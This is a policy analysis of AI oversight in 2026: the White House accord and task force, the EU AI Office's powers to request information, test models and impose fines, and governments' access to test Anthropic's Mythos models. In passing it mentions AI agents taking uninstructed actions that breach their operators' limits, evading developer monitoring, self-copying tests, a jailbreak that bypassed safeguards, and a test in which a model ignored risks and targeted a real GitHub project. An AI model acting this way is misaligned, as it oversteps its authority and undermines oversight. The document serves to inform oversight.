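On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* reports that the companies promised to set up internal teams to monitor what their models can do, have an independent committee oversee those teams, and work with independent outside auditors. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It carries no penalties, and companies do not have to publish the audit results, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*.

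The accord covers a different group of companies from CAISI's agreements. Microsoft has an agreement with CAISI but did not sign the accord, while Nvidia and Meta signed the accord but do not appear in CAISI's announcements. Auditors also have a different job from CAISI's testers, which is to examine whether a company follows its own procedures. They may have much better access to staff and records, but the company hires them and could replace them. The Associated Press investigation found that the administration had not explained how it would monitor the promises or what role government testing would have alongside the private audits.

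Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the White House task force on AI, said on 12 October that officials would not "sit around and wait" for companies to report on their own work. He suggests in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* that auditors could report to company boards while the government could still verify compliance and pursue enforcement. That would give the accord some legal force, but Kupor described it only as an option.

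By December the companies had at least accepted deadlines. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports what the White House said after a meeting on the 3rd. By 31 December 2026 the companies would form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a process to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". They committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and would aim to have independent board committees review compliance by then. Outsiders will be able to see whether a company has announced a process, but will struggle to tell whether it works unless audits are published.

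### The demand to report incidents

Trump announced the task force on 4 October and named it the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* lists three other members: Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering. None of the four comes from CAISI or the Commerce Department. Trump's announcement did not specify any powers for the group.

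On 9 October the task force said that developers must immediately disclose security incidents involving their models and remedy any harm. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported that the statement followed Anthropic's disclosure of incidents involving government systems. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reported that the visa applications prompted the task force's first "action". Anthropic itself had reported the applications to the government.

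The task force described reporting as a national security duty, not a voluntary step. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* found no mention of how the government would monitor compliance or what would happen to a company that did not report. As a group of advisers, the task force cannot create a legal duty without a statute or an agency that already has suitable powers and is willing to use them. Biden's order had relied on the Defense Production Act, but the task force has not publicly tied its demand to any comparable law.

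Clayton's remarks support the view that the duty was not yet legally binding. On 17 October he cited the visa incident as a reason why the task force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. The task force would have had little need to consider this if the statement of 9 October had already made reporting mandatory. Companies may comply anyway. Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) quotes the task force's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", and a company that sells to the government or needs export licences would have good reason to take this seriously.

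It was also undecided who would receive the reports. At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force asked Michael to design a process for developers to notify federal officials of breaches, hacks and other incidents. Hoefer (2026) argues in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that AI harms would be easier to deal with if everyone worked from a shared factual record. A process designed at the Pentagon might provide such a record to officials with security clearances, but it is less likely to provide one to scientists. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that choosing Clayton and Michael frames AI safety as a national security matter requiring secrecy.

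CAISI's role so far has been to help write guidance on handling incidents, but this has not made it the recipient of incident reports. On 16 October it joined the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency in publishing NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which contains ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. The practices cover preparation, detection, response and recovery. The last three practices deal with reporting: coordinate with those affected, notify the government, and share information publicly.

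The guidance defines an incident much more broadly than SB 53 does. An agent causes a "control incident" when it takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits, even if nobody is hurt. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that an unauthorised payment or message to an outsider could qualify, and that the guidance also covers near misses. The visa applications would fit this definition well. However, if an agent follows instructions that an attacker hid in a web page, the guidance counts the action as instructed. The developer would treat it as an ordinary cyberattack, even though scientists would want to know how easily the attacker took control.

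American developers must report a narrow set of grave events under California law, and the federal government asks them to report a much wider set that includes near misses. The wider set would be more useful to scientists, since serious disasters should be rare and near misses can reveal the same weaknesses earlier, but companies can more easily leave these events out because reporting them is voluntary.

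The government has offered developers little protection in return for reporting. Clayton said that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website. The June order directs prosecutors to prioritise crimes that involve AI, and on 5 November the Justice Department announced a task force to coordinate such cases. The task force is the department's main point of contact with Clayton's group, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). If an agent breaks into a system without being told to, its developer may not have committed a crime, because the law generally requires intent. But before a company's lawyers let engineers write a frank incident report, they will want to know whether prosecutors can read it. NASA's reporting system attracted pilots partly because they knew whether prosecutors could read their reports.

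On 12 November the task force discussed how operators of critical infrastructure could report cyberattacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that Michael also described progress on national standards for developers' incident reports, five weeks after the task force had said that developers must report immediately. The 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats was due to expire in December.

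The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and the federal government's responsibilities, according to The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*. Counted from Trump's announcement, the deadline is 1 February 2027. Even if the task force recommends only voluntary federal standards, California could give them legal force. SB 53 allows the state to accept federal incident-reporting rules or guidance in place of its own if they are at least as strict. A developer that chose to follow the federal version and then failed to would break California law.

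## The EU AI Office: what the law lets it demand

The EU AI Office can base each of its demands on an article of the AI Act, whereas the White House task force told developers to report incidents without naming a law that required them to. Since 2 August 2026, the Office has been able to require documents from companies that provide general-purpose AI models, test the models, and seek restrictions on dangerous ones. Companies that refuse risk a fine. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, notes that the powers cover any company offering such a model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters. The Office is part of the European Commission, which formally sends the requests and imposes the fines.

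Legislators finished the rules just before the powers took effect. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act from 27 July. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, but the Commission's online edition of the Act shows no changes to the articles on requests, tests, measures and fines for models. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026), which took effect on 10 August, sets out the detailed procedure. CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, had asked for "significant improvements" to the draft.

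The Commission must wait another year, until August 2027, to enforce the rules for models that were already on the market before August 2025, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, the two models in UK AISI's tests of self-copying, both came out before August 2025, so the Office cannot yet compel their developers to explain how they tested the models.

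### What companies must document and report

Article 53 of the Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content.

Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable ones. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes a model is in this category if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* summarises the extra duties: evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. Developers that publish their models' weights have the same duties.

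Companies must comply whether or not the Office contacts them, and they can be fined for breaching either article. But apart from incident reports and the public summary, the Act doesn't require them to share most of the resulting information until someone asks for it.

The Act may also apply to some models that only a company's own staff use. Its duties normally begin when a provider places a model on the EU market. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that this includes building the model into the provider's own AI system and putting that system into service. The exception for purely internal uses does not cover models with systemic risk. A developer's most capable internal model could therefore fall under the Act before the public can use it. But if staff used the model only in the United States, the developer could argue that EU law did not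 apply.

### Requests for information

Under Article 91, the Commission may ask a provider for the documentation drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, or for any other information needed to assess the provider's compliance with the Act. It may also request information on behalf of the scientific panel, a group of outside experts who advise the Office.

The Commission's requests must be linked to compliance, which limits what scientists could learn from them. A researcher might want a year of usage statistics to study how AI companions affect people's autonomy. The Commission could request those statistics if they were relevant to the provider's assessment of systemic risks, but not simply because they would be useful for research.

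The Office can begin with a "structured dialogue", a discussion with the company before any formal request. Even this step has a legal effect, because the Commission normally has five years to fine a company for a breach, and an invitation to a structured dialogue restarts that period. The total is generally limited to ten years, however often the period restarts.

A formal request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The company can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline. Its lawyers may reply for it, but the company remains responsible for what they write.

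The Office can also learn what to ask about from whistleblowers and complaints. It has launched a tool for whistleblowers, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Businesses that build on another company's model can complain through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

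### Whether a company must answer a "simple" request

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, says that the first requests, from late August 2026, were titled "Simple request for information". Under EU competition law, a company does not have to answer a simple request, and the Commission can fine it only for giving an incorrect or misleading answer. The title could therefore suggest that model providers were free to ignore the requests.

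The Digital Omnibus added to the confusion by bringing the same kind of request into the AI Act. Under the new *Article 75a*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the Office can send either a simple request, which the recipient need not answer, or a formal decision, which the recipient must obey. A legal commentary on Mondaq calls the Office's requests legally binding but also says that companies need not respond to simple ones.

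Both statements can be true because Article 75a concerns AI systems, such as a chatbot, and Article 91 concerns the models inside them. Article 91 has only one kind of request, and the company "shall supply the information requested". Article 101 lists failure to comply with such a request as a ground for fines, separately from false or incomplete answers. A model provider therefore has to answer a request based on Article 91, even if the letter has "simple" in its title. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), a dpa news agency report, also describes the requests as binding.

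A company that stayed silent could still argue that the title had misled it, since the Commission can impose a fine only for intentional or negligent conduct. It could add that Article 91 requires the letter to warn of fines for bad answers, but not of fines for failing to answer. This defence would be hard to maintain after a reminder.

Article 75a lets the Office enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms when it is investigating an AI system that it supervises. These systems include those whose provider also built the underlying model, so the Office could inspect the European offices of a company that makes both a chatbot and the model behind it. It lacks this power for models, since the articles on models do not mention entering premises. Even when investigating a system, inspectors might find little about how an American developer tests its models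 if the engineers and their records are in California.

### Testing the model

Article 92 lets the Office test a model to check compliance if the company's answers are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after a warning from the scientific panel. In either case it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. Before it requests access, it may hold another structured dialogue with the company about its internal tests and safeguards.

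The Commission's decision must specify how the company is to provide access and by when. Depending on the purpose of the test, it can require:

- access through a programming interface or from inside the company
- the source code and the model weights
- access to the computers that run the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state during use

This access can include every level that the developer gives its own employees, and the developer must not impose constraints that would seriously hinder the test. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging of the testers' activity. Otherwise the developer could see which abilities the testers were looking for and might adjust the model to do well on those tests.

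UK AISI has to negotiate for this kind of access. It did not get GPT-5's full chain of thought or, as far as is known, any developer's unreleased weights. The Office could presumably demand both, but it would have to show that they were appropriate to the purpose of the test.

The law is less clear on whether the Office can insist on testing a model before release. Stan reports that it can. According to Arab48, a news site, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has argued that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. Article 92 does not mention timing. Many of the Act's duties begin only when a model reaches the market, so a developer could dispute a demand to test one it had not yet released or put into service.

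The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. When choosing them, it must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether they have had a contract with any developer, looking back at least 12 months. The experts must protect confidential information, and the developer can object if it thinks they are not independent. These checks make the results more credible but shrink an already small pool of candidates, because many people with experience of testing frontier models gained it by working with developers.

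A company that does not provide access risks a fine, just as it does if it ignores a request for information.

### Measures and fines

If the Commission finds a problem, it can use Article 93 to request changes where necessary and appropriate. It can tell a provider to bring its documentation into line with the Act, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also require safeguards if a test has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. The provider may instead offer its own safeguards during a structured dialogue. If the Commission accepts them, it can make them binding and close the matter.

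In urgent cases, the Commission's procedural rules let it act before opening formal proceedings. It can keep a model off the market if there appears to be a breach and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. British MPs have called for a regulator with a similar power. A company might challenge this power in court, because the Act provides for the Commission to write procedures for tests and fines, and blocking a release arguably goes beyond procedure.

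A company risks a fine if it breaches the Act's rules on models, ignores a request for information or answers it badly, refuses access for a test, or does not carry out a requested measure. The maximum fine in each case is 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The maximum fine for a provider with a turnover of €20 billion is €600 million, because 3% of its turnover exceeds €15 million. For providers with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, which would be 15% of a €100 million turnover.

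Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* gives a lower maximum fine, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for companies that ignore requests or deny access. In the example, this would reduce the maximum from €600 million to €200 million. But Article 101 contains no such lower maximum. The figures match those in Article 99(5), which, according to Mondaq, applies to incorrect or misleading information about AI systems.

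Before imposing the fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages plus annexes. The company can see the evidence against it, with other companies' secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see the unredacted documents if they agree not to show them to the company. The fine must be proportionate to the breach, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

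Because of these safeguards, imposing a fine could take many months. A company might risk a fine to delay an embarrassing answer until after a product launch.

### The Code of Practice

Articles 53 and 55 are broad. For instance, they require a provider to evaluate its model without specifying which tests to run. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the EU published in July 2025, fills in much of the detail. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it meets its duties under the Act.

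The safety chapter is meant for models with systemic risk. A signatory must send the Office a model report by the time it releases such a model. Unlike a system card, the report has required contents. It must describe the model, its test results and its safeguards, and explain why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. The company must update the report when the risks change materially.

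The Code also sets deadlines for the first report of a serious incident. They run from the time the company learns that its model was involved, and depend on what happened:

| Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
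| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The company then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. These reports would give the Office a fuller account than a single early notice, which a company has to write before it knows exactly what went wrong.

Signatories must also have independent outside evaluators test their models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company searched early and could not find anyone qualified. The second exception is realistic because qualified evaluators are scarce, but it could also excuse a company that did not search very hard.

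The Commission's list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter. The Office can still request information from a company that refuses to sign, and may do so more often because it has no standard report from which to judge the company's compliance. Signing also has a modest legal benefit, since the Commission must consider a company's commitments under the Code when it decides the size of a fine.

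Scientists outside the Office get much less information under the Code. Signatories need to publish summaries of their model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Most people who write scientific assessments therefore don't have access to the fullest reports, which are available to the regulator.

### Staff and testing capacity

The Office gained the power to demand model weights before it had finished building places to test them. In September 2026, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission was working on its own secure test environments and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. Until these are ready, the Office can test models through an interface, on the developer's own computers, or in an appointed expert's laboratory.

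In 2025 the Commission said the Office had more than 125 staff. They included lawyers, economists and people who promote the use of AI, so only some of them could run a difficult cyber evaluation. The Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, according to Mätzler. In TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen acknowledges that models are becoming harder to assess and that testers need considerable expertise and enough time. The Commission therefore accompanied its first requests to companies with guidance on how outside evaluations should work.

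This guidance lets the Office influence tests it could not run itself, but the Office must still judge whether the companies' evaluators did good work. UK AISI's longer experience of testing helps it tell whether a poor score reflects a weak model or a badly designed test. The Office will need similar experience to make full use of its powers.

The AI Office's place in the Commission may also affect how freely companies talk to it. According to slides published by the Council of the European Union, the Office does not need to become a separate agency because the Commission already enforces competition law and other digital laws. A company might worry that its answers about a model could help another part of the Commission bring a case against it. Article 75a limits the use of information about AI systems to the purposes of the AI Act. Articles 91 and 92, which cover models, contain no such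 limit, so companies have to rely on the Act's general confidentiality rule.

### The scientific panel

The Act formally links the Office to outside scientists. The Commission appointed a panel of 60 experts in 2026, as ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026) reported on 2 June. Most members are academics, and the others come from public bodies, independent research and civil society, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Scientific Panel* page. Members serve renewable 24-month terms, and no more than three may be nationals of the same country. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an Irish researcher on AI risk, chairs the panel.

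Under *Article 90*, the panel can send the Office a "qualified alert", a formal warning, if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk category. The alert must give reasons, describe the relevant facts and name a contact at the company. After informing the AI Board, the Commission may request information or test the model. *Recital 163*, a passage from the Act's preamble published by Mishcon de Reya, refers to alerts that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", but Article 90 lets the Commission decide whether to act.

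The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a company, though it cannot contact the company directly. The panel must justify its request, the information must be necessary and proportionate for the panel's tasks, and the Commission can refuse. For example, if published research showed that a model can evade its developer's monitoring, the panel could ask the Commission to obtain the developer's own monitoring tests. If the Commission requested them, the developer would face a fine for refusing to supply them. The International AI Safety Report has no comparable power to obtain information from companies.

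Panel members can help check data as well as request them. The Commission can appoint them to test a model without first holding an open call for experts. On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models, on whether people can still monitor models effectively, and on AI that improves itself.

The panel's members include Yoshua Bengio, who leads the International AI Safety Report, and Markus Anderljung, who helped write Kolt and colleagues' reporting scheme. The same people can therefore advise the regulator on confidential evidence and write public assessments, but each member has signed a declaration of confidentiality. If Bengio learned of an unpublished test result through the panel, he could use it when advising the Office but could not cite it in the report.

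### What the Office can pass on

Article 78 of the Act imposes a general duty of confidentiality on those who apply the Act. Recital 167, which explains the purpose of the rule, lists the main interests they must protect: intellectual property, business information and trade secrets, the effective enforcement of the Act, public and national security, legal proceedings, and classified information. Much of the data that scientists want could fall under at least one of these.

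What the Office can share depends on who would receive it.

| Recipient | What it could receive | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Company information necessary for its tasks | Members must keep it confidential |
| Experts appointed to test a model | Access to the model and related information | They must be independent and have adequate security |
| National authorities in the EU | Model information relevant to whether a high-risk AI system complies | They must keep it confidential |
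| A company facing a fine | Evidence in the Commission's file, including other companies' documents | Only its outside advisers see most secrets |
| UK AISI, CAISI and other foreign institutes | Testing methods and published findings | Confidential data would need consent or a specific legal basis |
| The public | Information without protected secrets | Companies can object to disclosure |

Under Article 75, as adopted in 2024, a national authority that cannot get the information it needs about a model can apply to the AI Office. The Office must then, within 30 days, supply whatever information it considers relevant, though no similar deadline applies to scientists.

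Foreign institutes are in a weaker position because they have no role in enforcing the Act. The Office could explain to others in the international network of institutes how it had tested a model without revealing the results, but it could share a developer's unpublished scores far less easily.

A developer also has some reason to be careful about volunteering information. If it gives the Commission documents that become part of another company's case, the procedural rules treat it as having agreed to let that company have access to them, subject to the protection of secrets. The rules offer no safe harbour in return. For example, a developer might describe a weakness it had found in its own safeguards and suspected in a rival's. If the Commission then brought a case against the rival, the rival's outside experts might read the description.

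A company's claim that information is secret does not bind the Commission. In proceedings that could lead to a fine, the Commission can require the company to justify each claim of confidentiality and provide a version of the document with the secrets removed. If the company does neither, the Commission may treat the document as containing no secrets. It can also disclose a genuine secret if there is an overriding interest in disclosure. The company then has a week to object. If it objects, the Commission must issue a reasoned decision and wait at least another week before disclosing the secret.

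Outside such proceedings, the Office could probably still publish aggregated findings without revealing anyone's trade secrets, such as how many of the ten most advanced providers had used outside evaluators or how many serious incidents they had reported in a year. This is close to what Pouget and colleagues wanted from a trusted intermediary, and the Office could make every provider answer the same questions. But the articles on requests and tests do not require it to publish such summaries, whereas California's emergency office will have to produce one every year from 2027.

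## Claude Mythos: which governments could test it, and when

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the EU AI Office could not yet use its power to demand access to a model. UK AISI has no such power, but Anthropic had already given it the model. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did not begin testing a Mythos model until September. By then Britain was also without the newest version, and the US government appears to have been partly responsible. Britain's earlier access is therefore weak evidence that companies share more with an institute that cannot punish them.

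### The versions and the dates

Anthropic has released several Mythos models, and news reports often call all of them "Mythos". Anthropic supplied Mythos Preview to its partners through its Project Glasswing programme. Mythos 5 replaced it in June. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes Mythos 5 as the same underlying model as Fable 5, with the safeguards lifted in some areas. Mythos 5.1 followed in September. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.1*, it is the restricted counterpart of Fable 5.1, which anyone can buy. Anthropic has since added Mythos 5.2.

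| Date in 2026 | Model | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Before 7 April | Mythos Preview | UK AISI receives early access |
| 13 April | Mythos Preview | UK AISI publishes its findings |
| April | Mythos models | The EU and Anthropic begin about five months of talks |
| May | OpenAI's cyber model | OpenAI offers it to the EU |
| Early June | Mythos Preview | Anthropic extends access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries |
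| Early June | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Anthropic launches both |
| 12 June | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | The US bars foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic disables both for all customers |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 | Some trusted partners regain access |
| 30 June | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | The US lifts its restrictions |
| July | Mythos 5 | UK AISI is testing the model |
| 2 August | All general-purpose models | The AI Office's enforcement powers begin |
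| Early September | Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic releases it to US organisations only |
| 10 September | Mythos 5 | The Commission confirms that ENISA has access |
| 24 September | New OpenAI and Anthropic models | Politico reports a White House request to withhold them from UK AISI |
| 12 October | "Latest generation" of models | Britain announces that UK AISI is testing them |
| 1 December | GPT-6.2 Astra | UK AISI publishes tests of a pre-release version |

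The table can include only what governments and companies have disclosed. In January 2026, a parliamentary question asked whether UK AISI had received the latest OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta models before release. Narayan replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on models being tested, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). UK AISI may therefore have had access that the table omits.

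### April and May: Britain has the model and the EU is negotiating

UK AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Mythos Preview for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). UK AISI published its findings six days after Anthropic's announcement, and security experts cited them widely. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* says governments do not want to depend on companies' own claims or on classified American assessments. In April, UK AISI's report was the main alternative available to them.

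The Commission also met Anthropic in the spring but did not get access to the model then. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the negotiations lasted five months, so they began around the time of the April announcement. OpenAI offered the EU its own comparable cyber model sooner, in May.

In early June Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries access to Mythos Preview, as MLex's *Anthropic expands Mythos access to 150 new organizations in 15 countries* reported, so it was not keeping the model from foreigners in general. Those organisations were getting the model to protect their own systems, whereas a public agency might publish its findings or share them with a regulator. Anthropic may have wanted to settle with the Commission how findings would be handled first, though neither side has explained the delay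 in detail.

### June: the United States bars foreign nationals

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US government ordering it to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter included no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that the government believed it had learned of a way to bypass some of the models' protections.

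The Commerce Department had invoked an export control power it seldom uses. Export controls normally stop goods or technology from leaving a country, but they can also apply to foreigners who use the technology inside it. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Senator Gillibrand's office, describes the concern as a "narrow jailbreak finding" and says the department and the company negotiated privately for the next 18 days.

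The directive's wording covered UK AISI's British staff as much as any other foreigners. RUSI quotes it as applying to people "whether inside or outside of the United States", and the quoted text does not exempt allied governments. Four days later, a minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI was one of only a handful of organisations that had access to "both Mythos and Fable" before their release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The minister did not specify which Mythos, but Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so UK AISI had early access to that model either way. That early access did not give Britain a right to keep using either model.

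Some trusted partners regained Mythos 5 on 26 June. The department lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June, but not all former users of Mythos 5 regained access. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, the company restored the model "for a set of US organizations" after the US government approved this. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic was still working with the US government on wider access. An EU agency that wanted the model after June therefore probably needed the US government's agreement, at least informally, as well as Anthropic's.

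UK AISI was nevertheless testing Mythos 5 in July. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes an investigation of something that went wrong during one of the institute's tests that month. Britain was therefore without the model for a few weeks at most, if the ban interrupted its work at all.

At a meeting in Seoul, delegates from national AI safety institutes asked to see relevant US government information earlier if Washington planned more restrictions like those on Mythos. Kim Myuhng-joo, the head of South Korea's institute, said that tighter American and Chinese controls could put countries outside the leading group at a strategic disadvantage (Yoo, 2026, *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*). In *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the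 British think tank Chatham House called the American approach volatile and argued that it undercut global safety and governance.

### September: the EU gets Mythos 5

On 10 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Mythos 5 after Anthropic had given it access. He credited "constructive engagement" with the company, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). The News International's *EU cybersecurity agency granted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model for testing* (2026) reported that ENISA wanted to evaluate the model's cyber capabilities and security defences.

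News reports give two figures for how long the EU waited for access. BDM counts five months from the talks in April, while Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) counts three months from the release of Mythos 5 to selected partners in June. The three-month figure is fairer for comparing access to Mythos 5 itself, and the five-month figure shows how long the EU went without any Mythos model.

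By the time ENISA had Mythos 5, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 to American organisations. ENISA could still learn a great deal from the older model, because attackers may eventually get something similar and European companies need to know which of their defences would fail. But its tests could not show the EU what the newest model could do, and they came far too late to influence the release of Mythos 5.

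Regnier's statement did not mention any plan to publish the results. Scientists outside ENISA benefited from UK AISI's access in April because the institute published an account of its tests. If ENISA keeps its findings for European governments and companies, its access will improve Europe's defences without adding to the evidence that scientific assessors can cite.

### September: Britain goes without Mythos 5.1

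UK AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1 before its release. This was the first time Anthropic had left it out of pre-release testing, according to Kelly's (2026) *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The institute acknowledged this in a letter published that month, writing that Anthropic had "made clear" at the time of release that no organisation outside the United States had the model. It added that it spoke with Anthropic daily and had long-standing arrangements to test developers' models, as quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*.

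The letter presents Britain's exclusion as part of a general rule and does not suggest a dispute. It also implies that ENISA did not have Mythos 5.1 when Anthropic released it. In early September, then, the British institute and ENISA could both obtain Mythos 5, but neither had Mythos 5.1.

It is less clear who decided this. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported that Anthropic had declined to submit the model, which makes the decision sound like the company's own. Anthropic said in its announcement that it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to extend access to more partners at home and abroad. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit, the company gave UK AISI no explanation.

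On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Stan (2026) gives these details in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* and adds that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far.

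The official's description of a standing policy is hard to reconcile with UK AISI's earlier work. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that same month, and the Lords had heard in June that it also had access to Fable 5 before release. American agencies may have looked at those models first and finished early enough for UK AISI to have them before release. Or the policy may have been newer, or less consistently applied, than the official suggested.

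Two days before the Politico report, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the request covered these models. Britain lost less than it did with Mythos 5.1. Once a model is on general sale, UK AISI can test the public version as any customer can, although with the safeguards on and too late to affect the release. When only approved organisations may use a model, testers need the company's permission to test it at all.

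### October and after: how much access returned

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had withdrawn its request. American developers could now give Britain early access without "running afoul" of the administration, according to a Reuters summary in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The change did not oblige any company to hand over a model.

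Narayan announced the outcome in a speech the next day. He said that Britain had worked with the US government and the developers "to retain access", and mentioned talks at the UN and at a gathering hosted by King Charles at Dumfries House in Scotland. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) also said that Britain would keep its access. The word "retain" was diplomatic, and The Indian Express noted that ministers had never confirmed that UK AISI had lost access more widely. The speech did not list the models that the institute was testing.

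Narayan named only one model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. According to Politico, the White House request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so the mention of a Google model was weak evidence that those two companies had resumed sharing their models.

UK AISI's pre-release test of GPT-6.2 Astra, published on 1 December, is better evidence about OpenAI. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) summarises the test. OpenAI released the model in mid-November, according to TRT Haber, so UK AISI probably received it after the October announcement.

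UK AISI's access to Anthropic's newer models is more doubtful. On 23 October the company and UK AISI each published an analysis of the July incident, so they were still working closely together. But that work was on Mythos 5, which Britain had access to before the dispute. UK AISI has not announced any test of Mythos 5.1 or 5.2, though it may be testing both without saying so, given the government's policy on commentary.

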